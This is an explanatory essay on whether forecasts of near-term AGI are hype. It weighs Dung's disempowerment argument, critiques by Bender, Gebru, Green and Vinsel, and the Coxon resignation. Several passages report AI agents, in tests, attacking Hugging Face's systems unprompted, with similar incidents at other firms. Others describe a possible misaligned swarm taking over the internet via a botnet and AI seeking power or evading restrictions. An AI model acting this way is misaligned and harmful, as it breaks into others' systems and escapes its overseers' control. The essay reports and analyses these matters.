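# How to judge the charge that near-term AI timelines are hype or ideology

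## The claim that superhuman AI is near, and the charge that it is hype

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The two levels discussed most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is far more capable than any person in nearly every field. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, and some forecasters outside those companies, said that AI at or above the human level was a few years away at most. Many critics answer that this is hype, meaning promotion that presents a technology as more capable, certain or imminent than the evidence supports. They often argue that the claim comes from firms that sell AI, firms that want to help write the rules for it, or movements with a creed about humanity's future.

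"AGI" is loosely defined, so two people can disagree about whether it is two years away while expecting the same machines. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, reserves the term for AI that is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, a much higher standard than matching them at most intellectual work.

### How people state a timeline

To be checkable, a timeline needs a milestone, a date and a probability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the AI companies, gives all three. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, meaning he gave it a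 50% chance of happening by mid 2028.

His reasons were partly measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every five and a half months, and newer data led him to revise that to four. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. A critic can check the doubling time against METR's data, but the cut from three years to one is a judgement that requires more trust in the forecaster.

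Much of what the public hears is less exact. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, after which progress is rapid and perhaps hard to control. A month earlier, Fortune had reported that Altman thought AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. The two statements are compatible, since AI might speed up its own development well before it surpasses people in general, but someone who heard only the July remark could easily think he meant that AI had already surpassed human intelligence.

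Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave a narrower window in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. That incident made him worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He concluded that companies should slow down. He also said that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

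The most explicit forecast came on 10 November, again from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timelines, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

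Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI was multiplying the overall pace by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up for that month. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group does not sell AI models, but the question of where a forecast comes from still applies, because some of its inputs come from inside the industry. These include people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic, and a graph from Anthropic of how far it has automated its research.

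### The timing premise

Why fight over dates at all? Because a date does a particular job in arguments that AI endangers humanity. The timing premise is the step in such an argument which says that dangerously capable AI will arrive soon, usually within years or a few decades. Its place is easiest to see in an argument with every step written out, and Dung published one in the journal *AI and Society* in 2024, under the title "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI". By permanent disempowerment he means any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, extinction included. In slightly simpler wording, his premises are these:

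1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, which is to say that it will not try to do what its designers want.
4. If there is misaligned AI with this capability, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
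5. If such an AI tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The premises together imply that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Premise 5 is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed if it tried. He supports premise 2 by pointing to commercial and military incentives, and to how algorithms and cheap computing power tend to spread until many groups could build the same thing. He defends premise 3 by arguing that it is hard to specify everything people care about, and hard to make a system keep to a goal in situations unlike its training. For premise 4, he argues that power and freedom from human interference would be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

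People who call near timelines hype are attacking Premise 1, the premise about timing. Dung's version sets the date at 2100, which he chose as a compromise between a date late enough to be plausible and one early enough to matter to children alive now. Someone could reject every forecast for 2027 and still accept his premise. A critic who shows that a company exaggerated what its next model would do has evidence about the next few years, but needs further argument to draw conclusions about the rest of the century.

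Dung's case for premise 1 is mostly about scale. Language models had improved steadily as developers gave them more parameters, data and computing power, and he knew of no important capacity that failed to improve in this way. The gap between GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, and GPT-4, its best when he was writing, seemed to him larger than the gap between GPT-4 and human-level reasoning. He drew on a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who projected that the computing power available for training the largest models would grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. He added that even if scale proved insufficient, more years remained before 2100 than AI had existed as a field.

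He also considers people who think that present methods lack something intelligence requires, such as a causal model of the world or a body to perceive it with, and that more scale will not supply it. He replies that language models already show versions of most of these capacities, and that the doubters should say which one is missing and why it will not emerge. This dispute is about what AI systems can do or could come to do, and neither side has to ask who profits from the answer.

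Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives premise 1 a probability of 0.8, gives premises 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 0.8 each if the earlier premises are true, and treats premise 5 as certain. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If a critic persuades the reader to halve the probability of premise 1, the product also halves, to about 0.20. The reduction matters, but few people would ignore the remaining risk. These figures are also lower bounds, because the same outcome could happen in other ways, such as people deliberately setting a powerful AI on humanity.

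Critics distrust what companies say about premise 1 because enormous sums are at stake. Dung uses the enormous sums that Google, Microsoft and others have spent to support premise 2, since firms with so much to gain will build the most powerful AI they can. A reader can consistently accept both points, but it would be odd to cite the profit motive against the whole argument without noticing that premise 2 depends on it.

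### Explaining a claim by where it came from

A genealogical critique is an objection to a belief based on where the belief came from. One example comes from a briefing in September 2026, the month in which Amodei published his essay and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) quotes Ramón López de Mántaras, an emeritus professor at Spain's national research council, on whether AI could kill everyone or whether economic interests lay behind the warnings: "There is marketing, there is distraction and there is an attempt to shirk responsibility." In his view, talk of human-like abilities makes the systems look more advanced and autonomous than they are, which exaggerates their reach to investors and customers.

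Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, also rejected the alarm at the same briefing. He said there is at present no basis for claiming that the world is on the brink of an existential risk. That is a remark about the evidence, and whether it is true doesn't depend on AI companies' commercial interests. López de Mántaras's remark about marketing concerns the people making the claim and what they stand to gain.

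Critics who specialize in AI hype often work in his manner. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to recent posts on "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. The notes to the episode, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), describe the aim as unearthing the "core motivations" behind the posts. Bender has also made the other kind of objection. Dung cites her 2020 paper with Alexander Koller among works that hold that language models lack an ingredient of intelligence. The two objections need separate answers, so a reader who finds her account of the motives unfair still has to address the paper's argument, and vice versa.

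### Sincerity, reliability and truth

Suppose a used-car salesman tells a buyer that the gearbox is sound, and she then learns that he works on commission. She may doubt his sincerity (whether he believes what he says), his reliability (whether he is usually right about such things), or whether the gearbox is sound.

Whether the seller is honest, whether he is reliable and whether his claim is true are separate questions. He may try to lie but tell the truth by accident, because he has confused this car with another whose gearbox is failing. He may be honest but unreliable, because he loves the make, has never looked inside a gearbox and hears back only from happy customers. He may not care about the truth but still be reliable, because his employer makes him read from the inspector's sheet. Even an honest mechanic with a thirty-year record of good judgment will occasionally pass a cracked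 gearbox.

Each doubt needs different evidence. To judge the seller's sincerity, the buyer would want to know what he does when he has something to lose, such as whether he would let his sister buy the car. To judge his reliability, she would find his earlier customers and count how often his claims were right. To check the gearbox, she can have someone open it, after which the seller's character hardly matters.

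The seller's commission is a reason to trust his word about the gearbox less, but it doesn't show that the gearbox is broken. If his word was all she had, she should go back towards what she would have thought of any car of that age and mileage, whether that is a low opinion or a fairly high one.

The word "hype" covers all of these doubts, so it is easy to confuse them when judging AI timelines. An executive who holds a lot of stock in his company and spends his days among people who share his hopes might sincerely believe that superhuman AI is two years off and still be a bad judge of it. The AI Futures group, by contrast, disclosed that its model had given less than a 4% chance to what METR's estimate implied, which is evidence of its candour. If METR is right, the miss counts against the model's reliability. But the model erred by expecting AI to speed up research more slowly than it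 did, which is not an error one would expect from people inflating the technology.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false merely because of where it came from. Bringing up a claim's origin, or trusting the claim less because of it, is not a fallacy.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues applied for Rockefeller money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy chose the name largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, then the dominant approach. Concluding that machines cannot reason because the name began as branding would be an example of the genetic fallacy. Sinha argues instead that the vocabulary misleads the public and distorts law. The origin of the words is somewhat relevant to that claim, but how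 people understand them today would be better evidence.

### The order of work

Critics of hype tend to mix claims about motives with claims about machines, often in one sentence, so the first step is to separate them. The claims about motives are factual and can be wrong. One is that near timelines are marketing. Critics sometimes face this charge too, for what the historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, or criticism that builds on sellers' claims. Another is that the timelines serve regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation shaped to suit itself. A third is that they are ideology, for which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. Each claim needs to be checked against what the companies and movements have said and done.

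If a charge holds up, one still has to decide how a belief's tainted origin affects whether it is justified, which philosophers discuss under the name "debunking arguments". One also has to decide how much to discount the belief. "They would say that" might justify taking a few points off a forecast or disregarding it almost entirely, and critics rarely say which. The next step is to look for evidence about AI progress that does not depend on the companies' word.

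## Separating claims about motives from claims about the technology

Critics who call near timelines hype rely on four kinds of premise. Premises about motives concern what forecasters want, for instance that a company predicts superintelligence to attract investors. Premises about effects concern what people may do when they hear the forecast, such as neglect present harms or let a few firms gather too much power. Premises about concepts concern the words in the forecast, such as whether "superintelligence" means anything definite. Premises about the technology concern what AI systems can do now or could do later.

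The forecast of an Automated Coder by mid 2028 is false if AI is still too poor at software by then, and empty if nobody can say what would count as its coming true. A premise about the technology or about concepts can therefore count against the forecast directly. A premise about motives can't, although it can take away a reason to believe the forecast if the only reason was the company's word. Premises about the forecast's effects have even less to do with the date, because a false forecast can have the same effects as a true one if people believe it.

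### One op-ed, premise by premise

*Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), an op-ed published in MIT Technology Review in September, reviews several months of AI news. In late April, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents with their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a mathematical breakthrough, and Coxon resigned, warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Gebru and Bender ask whether these events are civilization-changing breakthroughs or only marketing. They could be both, since companies also advertise products that work.

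Their argument, which InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) sets out for Ukrainian readers, comes to eight premises:

1. Technology: security experts thought the hacking stories had more to do with OpenAI's negligence, and its failure to follow basic security practice, than with models acting on their own.
2. Technology: mathematicians who were at first impressed by OpenAI's results concluded that they were less new than they had seemed.
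3. Technology: programming and mathematics are convenient fields for tuning a model, because developers can check whether its answers are right.
4. Concept: terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue model" attribute agency to software products.
5. Motive: companies choose these terms deliberately, to make their products look powerful and to avoid legal and ethical responsibility.
6. Motive: the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate what its products can do, as hundreds of mathematicians warned in a joint statement.
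7. Effect: the terms draw attention away from the responsibility of the companies that build the software.
8. Effect: data centres affect the climate, people's health, electricity prices and water use, and these effects deserve attention.

Gebru and Bender conclude that policymakers and the public should not let the companies' sense of urgency rush them, and should listen to independent experts.

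Without the two premises about motives, the security experts' judgment still stands, but it has little bearing on what the models can do. Negligence may explain why nothing stopped OpenAI's agents, and it would put the company at fault, but it doesn't explain how the agents managed to break into another company's systems.

The mathematicians' criticism also doesn't depend on OpenAI's financial motives. Some of them accused the company of plagiarism, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University's Courant Institute, published a statement suggesting improper borrowing and attribution of other people's work. Other mathematicians can check such complaints against the proofs. If the complaints are right, that summer's results were weaker evidence of rapid progress than they first appeared, but that would not settle anything about later results.

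The remark about checkable fields matters more for timelines. When a program runs or a proof passes a checker, developers get an automatic signal to train on. Most jobs offer nothing like it; no test quickly shows, for example, whether a hospital merger was wise. If fast progress depends on such signals, it may not spread from software to the rest of office work. That would count against the AI Futures Project's estimate for the automation of all white-collar work, but much less against its forecasts for software engineering, which is a checkable field. And because AI companies do much of their research by writing and running code, progress in software could speed up the search for methods that work in other fields.

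Writers can easily meet the objection to words like "rogue" by saying that a program issued commands that broke into servers outside the test, without instructions to do so. This wording attributes no will to the program, and a security officer would find it just as worrying.

Without its premises about motives, the op-ed still makes a case that the summer's news was weaker evidence for approaching AGI than much of the coverage implied, though this doesn't yet show that AGI is far away. The op-ed properly uses those premises to explain why policymakers should consult experts who are independent of the companies. The premises are less convincing as an explanation of the news itself. Gebru and Bender describe Anthropic as disclosing its incidents proudly, but they describe Meta as disclosing its own reluctantly, and a reluctant admission is poor evidence of marketing.

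### Form without meaning

Bender has argued elsewhere, drawing on linguistics, that the technology itself cannot do what its promoters claim. Bender (2024) describes language as a system of signs, each pairing a form, such as a written word, with a meaning. Developers train language models only on the forms, by having them predict words or letters from the surrounding text. She argues that a model can't learn what is not in its training data, so it can't learn meaning, and that its output looks coherent because readers supply the meaning themselves.

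Bender (2022) said in slides for a talk that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. She and Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment. A highly intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable through which two stranded islanders exchange messages. After listening for a long time, it knows the patterns well enough to cut in and impersonate one of the islanders. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

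The idea got its popular name in 2021, when Bender, Gebru and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot is the language model, which strings words together by probability. Altman used the phrase in a 2022 tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The paper was mostly about the risks of building ever larger models. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, lists climate change and inequality among the problems that Bender and her co-authors said the models make worse.

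Even if Bender is right that language models understand nothing, that alone doesn't tell us when AI will arrive. A forecast such as the one for the Automated Coder is about what a system can do, and a system might do the work without understanding it, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what a game is. To draw a conclusion about timelines, the critic must also assume that some of the work requires understanding. The octopus story suggests that a system that learns only from the form of language will fail at problems that are truly new to it. Anyone can test that prediction by giving models problems unlike those in their training text. If the models solve them, either the problems didn't require understanding or a machine can acquire it from form, and in both cases the argument is no longer a reason to expect AI to arrive late.

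The premise that developers train models only on form is also out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford reference work on science, technology and society, Bender (2026) herself describes a later step in which people rate a model's output and developers use the ratings to adjust it. Developers can also train a model on whether its answers were right when those answers can be checked, as she and Gebru point out they can be in programming. A rating or a failed test gives some information about whether the output achieved its purpose. Bender could reply that a score is only a number and that the model still has no intention to communicate. She may be right, but a model that learns from the results of its own attempts is no longer in the octopus's position.

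Bender also explains why people see understanding where she thinks there is none. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions. If the user typed "You hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so he wouldn't see her conversations with it. Bender writes that people have to imagine a mind behind any text to make sense of it, and that they do this by reflex even when a mechanical process produced the text.

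This too explains a belief by where it comes from, but it does so better than most remarks about profit, because it identifies a process that would make people believe in a thinking machine whether or not there was one. Someone who expects AGI soon mainly because of what it is like to talk to a chatbot should take this explanation seriously. It has no force against evidence that doesn't depend on the reflex, such as whether a program passes its tests.

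Bender also doubts the tests. She writes that when companies speak of a model's "capabilities", they are extrapolating from its scores on particular, finite sets of questions. She considers such claims unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance. She is right to warn about extrapolation, since a model can do well on questions labelled "reasoning" without reasoning. But the demand for a theory is too strong. Doctors knew from treating many patients that aspirin relieved pain, some seventy years before John Vane explained how in 1971. Her doubt does support judging models by their results on varied real work, where it is harder to mistake one ability for another.

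### A vague word and a precise forecast

In the same article, Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies and never has. People use the term for programs that calculate the likely shape of a protein, choose moves in chess or Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same person and generate text, and even for systems whose makers claim to tell from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal. Bender writes that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. Putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, and it lets salespeople use customers' impressions of a fluent chatbot to sell something else.

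Remembering this would help a hospital manager choose diagnostic software, but "separate and purpose-built" is a poor description of language models. Although Bender lists translation software and text generators separately, people now use a single language model to translate, write programs and answer tax questions.

Bender's discussion of the word "general" is more useful for judging timelines. Researchers who say that a system generalizes may mean that it works on new data, or that one type of algorithm suits many tasks if developers train it separately for each. Or they may be aiming for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. She thinks that researchers have treated the size of a dataset, or the variety of tasks in a test, as a stand-in for generality, and have then made unsupported claims about general "understanding" of images or language. A forecaster who predicts AGI should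 explain which kind of generality they expect and what would show that it had arrived.

But forecasters can predict when a precisely defined ability will arrive even if the word for the whole field is vague. "Medicine" covers surgery, vaccines and talking therapies, which have no mechanism in common, yet in 1970 someone could still have forecast the year of the last natural case of smallpox. Similarly, the AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder milestone by a choice that a company would make about its staff, and replacing "artificial intelligence" with "software" in the definition would leave much the same forecast. Bender also objects that "intelligence" is an ill-defined concept which rests on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's mental abilities, but the milestone doesn't require such a number.

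Her objection is much stronger against forecasts that consist of little except the word. Altman's remark about being in the singularity is hard to check for this reason. Sinha recounts that President Trump argued at the United Nations in September 2026 for calling frontier AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. If the new name caught on, the claim "superintelligence has arrived" would become true without any change in the technology.

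Critics of AI have the same difficulty with their vocabulary. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that people who protest against "AI" as though it were a single agent unintentionally reinforce corporate hype and power, because the term does not refer to one coherent thing. If that is right, "AI will never replace programmers" needs as much clarification as "AI will replace programmers by 2028".

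### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna, a former member of Google's Ethical AI team, brought these arguments to a wider public in *The AI Con* (2025). They distinguish AI boosters, who promise that the technology will transform the world for the better, from AI doomers, who warn that it may destroy the world. According to a review in the magazine Eye, they argue that doomers add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance and value while ignoring the threats it already poses to people and the planet. They think both groups wrongly assume that AI is, or soon will be, as powerful as its sellers claim. Bender told the broadcaster KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do".

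Agreement between two opposed camps is not evidence against what they agree on. The engineers who want to build a dam and the villagers who live below the site agree that it will hold back a great deal of water. To show that the premise shared by the two AI camps is false, Bender and Hanna need evidence about the technology.

Bender's 2026 article describes a 2022 survey by Deborah Raji and colleagues of a database of documented AI failures. Some systems had been built for tasks that were impossible in principle or in practice. Others were badly engineered or broke down in ordinary use, and sellers overstated or falsified what their products did. Raji and colleagues also found that most work on AI, including proposed regulation, assumed that the systems functioned as claimed, and that this assumption generally lacked support. These findings are a good reason not to take a seller's description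 of a present product on trust, but they are weaker evidence about timelines. A database of failures doesn't count successes, so it can't show how often systems fail, and failures recorded by 2022 don't limit what later systems can do.

Bender and Hanna also argue from history. "As long as there's been research on AI, there's been AI hype", they write in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book. Early researchers promised more than they could deliver. Bender points to two official reports, the ALPAC report of 1966 in the United States and the Lighthill report of 1973 in Britain. Both contrasted great enthusiasm with lacklustre results, and research funding fell after each. This record justifies some caution about the field's promises. But the reports were evidence against the promises of their day because they examined what the research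 had produced, and an equivalent report today would have to examine present systems in the same way.

Boosters and doomers also agree on less than the argument suggests. They share a belief about how much AI will be able to do, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Boosters typically expect AI to do what its owners want. Dung's third premise is that some of it won't, which is not a claim that would help sell AI. The shared belief about capabilities doesn't commit a person to the industry's politics either. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, responded to the summer's reports by telling readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively".

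### The distraction argument

Bender and Hanna make a claim about effects when they say that doomers ignore present threats. Bender repeated it in May 2026, in a BBC article on why AI companies want people to fear them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as calling the companies' warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She said the companies were distracting the public from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

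The argument is common enough that Torben Swoboda and colleagues included it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), where "existential risk" means the danger of human extinction or of something comparably final. A simple version has two premises:

1. Talk about future catastrophe takes attention and resources away from harms that AI is doing now.
2. The present harms deserve that attention more.

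The conclusion is that people should talk less about catastrophe.

The first premise is a factual claim about the public, and it isn't obviously true. Sinha observed that in September 2026 worries about safety took over popular and political discussion of AI, as they seem to do at least once a year. That fits the premise, but establishing it would require showing that data centres and low-paid data workers got less attention that month than they otherwise would have. They might have got more, if people alarmed by Coxon's resignation started reading about the industry. Researchers could test this by comparing coverage before and after such episodes, or by giving some people an article about catastrophe and then asking everyone how much they worry about present harms.

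The second premise, that talk of dangerous AI distracts from more important things, already includes a view about timelines. How much attention a future harm deserves depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is and how soon it might come. If someone mentions a smell of gas while their family is discussing damp in the bathroom, the remark is a distraction only if there is no gas. Similarly, a critic needs some reason to think that dangerous AI is unlikely or distant before calling talk of it a distraction. The critic can then use the argument to say what people should discuss, but not as evidence that dangerous AI is distant, because the argument already assumes this.

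Bender's version also includes a motive, since she thinks the companies want to distract the public. Whether the warnings have that effect is a separate question, because sincere warnings could crowd out other subjects and a cynical campaign to change the subject could fail. People with either set of concerns sometimes want the same response. Gebru and Bender want companies to be held accountable for what their software does to other people's computers, and so do people who fear that the next such incident will be much worse.

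### Hype as entrenchment

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's School of Information, has gone furthest in basing a critique of AI hype on its effects. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, a paper for an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, Green (2026) describes hype as speculative, industry-led stories that portray AI as "transformative, inevitable, and urgently necessary". He writes that most critics think the problem with these stories is that they are inaccurate, and so recommend teaching people more about how AI works. Green sets accuracy aside and examines what the stories do for the industry politically and economically.

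He argues that they help AI become entrenched, meaning that power and resources concentrate in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly across sectors, and the public has no democratic say over where the technology is going. He thinks better-informed citizens would not be enough to change this, so he recommends "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and building collective power to pursue other paths for AI. He offers a playbook of tactics, with examples from movements already resisting entrenchment.

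An accurate forecast can be hype in Green's sense. Suppose a company correctly announces that its software will do the work of most accountants within two years. Accounting firms hurry to sign contracts, investors pour in money, and legislators decide it is too late to object. The announcement has all the effects Green objects to in hype, even though it is true. His argument therefore gives no reason to think the timing premise is false. If anything, a reader who accepts both his argument and a short timeline should worry more about entrenchment, because a company whose AI could really replace most office workers would gain more power than one that had only persuaded people it could.

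Readers can easily miss that "hype" in Green's sense does not imply exaggeration, because in ordinary use it does. A reader who learns from Green that near timelines are hype and concludes that they must be exaggerated has confused the two meanings. Contestation can cause a similar error. If campaigners undermine an executive's legitimacy, fewer people will believe his forecasts, including any that are well founded.

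Green's objection to calling AI inevitable is relevant to timelines in one way. People decide how many data centres to build and which uses of AI to permit, so a movement of the kind he describes might delay advanced AI. The better forecasts, such as the one by Lifland and colleagues, include an explicit condition to allow for this.

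## Testing the marketing charge

The most common claim about motives is that saying AI is near, or near and deadly, helps sell it. The journalist Brian Merchant argued this in the Los Angeles Times in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes his reasoning that a company needn't worry about scaring customers away if its product is "the fearsome power that your service promises".

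The claims that powerful AI is near and that it is deadly would have to work as marketing in different ways. A company that says its software will do most office work by 2028 gives investors an obvious reason to hurry. It is less obvious why the company should add that the software may then kill everyone. The usual answer is that this warning implies the product is very powerful.

### Criti-hype

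Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech supplied the vocabulary for this charge in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong", where he defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was describing critics who accept a seller's account of what a technology can do and object only to the consequences.

One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which former technology workers warn that social media companies can steer people's behaviour. Another was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which says the same companies have great power to predict and change what people do. Vinsel objected that the companies make the same claims to advertisers, and that there was little evidence their methods worked so well. Joseph Bernstein, whom Techdirt also quotes, made a similar point about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that supposedly swung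 votes with Facebook data. He argued that the story, if true, meant Facebook's advertisements were worth a great deal of money.

Vinsel thought that academics, as well as sellers, gain when a technology seems momentous. For decades funders had paid academics to study the ethics of one "emerging technology" after another, including nanotechnology. He borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the ones people have now. He wanted critics to find out what a technology really does before warning about it, and to study the ordinary troubles of technology already in use.

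This is good advice, but it means nobody can identify criti-hype from the form of the criticism. People who warned about the atomic bomb in 1945 also accepted its makers' account of what it could do, and that account was correct. A critic who calls an AI warning criti-hype must already have grounds for thinking the sellers' claims are false.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Vinsel wrote about technology in general. Two years earlier, in July 2019, Jessica Taylor had made a similar charge specifically about AI timelines in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She wrote from inside the field, having worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

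Taylor's essay opens with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably come within 20 years. The organisation said it was keeping many of its reasons for believing this secret because publishing them would help somebody build AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

Taylor then explained why such claims might spread whether or not they were true. A project leader who wants a lot of money has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon. Her example was Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a promise of more than a billion euros in European funding, but it did not produce a simulated brain.

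Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and other governments started their own programmes to avoid falling behind. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals.

Taylor's argument covers nonprofits as well as companies, since donors also give more readily to an organisation whose problem is urgent. A forecaster can therefore face the charge without selling AI. But the argument is strongest when the forecaster's reasons are hidden. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, inputs and mistakes, so outsiders can look for errors instead of guessing at motives. A company that points to unreleased models, or to how much its own staff say AI helps them, is asking for the kind of trust that Taylor thought nobody should give.

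The 2019 claim that provoked her essay also left room for AGI to arrive as late as about 2039. Seven years after that claim, forecasters who publish their reasons expect something comparable much sooner. That doesn't prove the organisation had good reasons at the time, but it does show that careful people can later reach, by other means, a claim that looked exactly like a fundraising device.

### Coxon, Hubinger and their critics

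The charge became common again in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

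Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

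The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, summarised Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". That would mean by about 2030, whereas Hubinger's own wording covers the period to 2036. Readers judging timelines should check the original sentence, because people can exaggerate a date when they repeat it, even if they aren't marketing anything.

A week later, Richard Seymour answered both men in the socialist magazine Jacobin. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls such warnings criti-hype. Vinsel coined that word for critics who believe the sellers' claims, but Seymour applies it to warnings from the sellers' own staff. He argues that saying a technology could end humanity also implies that it deserves an enormous share of society's resources. On this reasoning, the danger even justifies building it, because if conscientious people hold back, less scrupulous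 ones will get there first.

Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks they are mistaken about the machines, and that their mistake is useful to the industry. In his view, they wrongly treat a language model's "goals" as real causes. He writes that a model is a fixed function with no inner life, and has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. He thinks the fantasy begins when people imagine such a goal producing further goals, such as staying switched on.

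This claim about the technology is weaker than it looks, because a system can cause harm without an inner life. A thermostat wired to the wrong room can overheat a house. The question is whether a system trained to complete long tasks will also do things that help with nearly any task, such as getting around a restriction, and we can only answer it by observing such systems. In any case, Seymour disputes the "deadly" half of the warning, not the date.

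The day after Jacobin published Seymour's article, it ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips accepts that the industry exaggerates but denies that this settles anything about the danger, and wants to confront the danger through unions and state regulation together.

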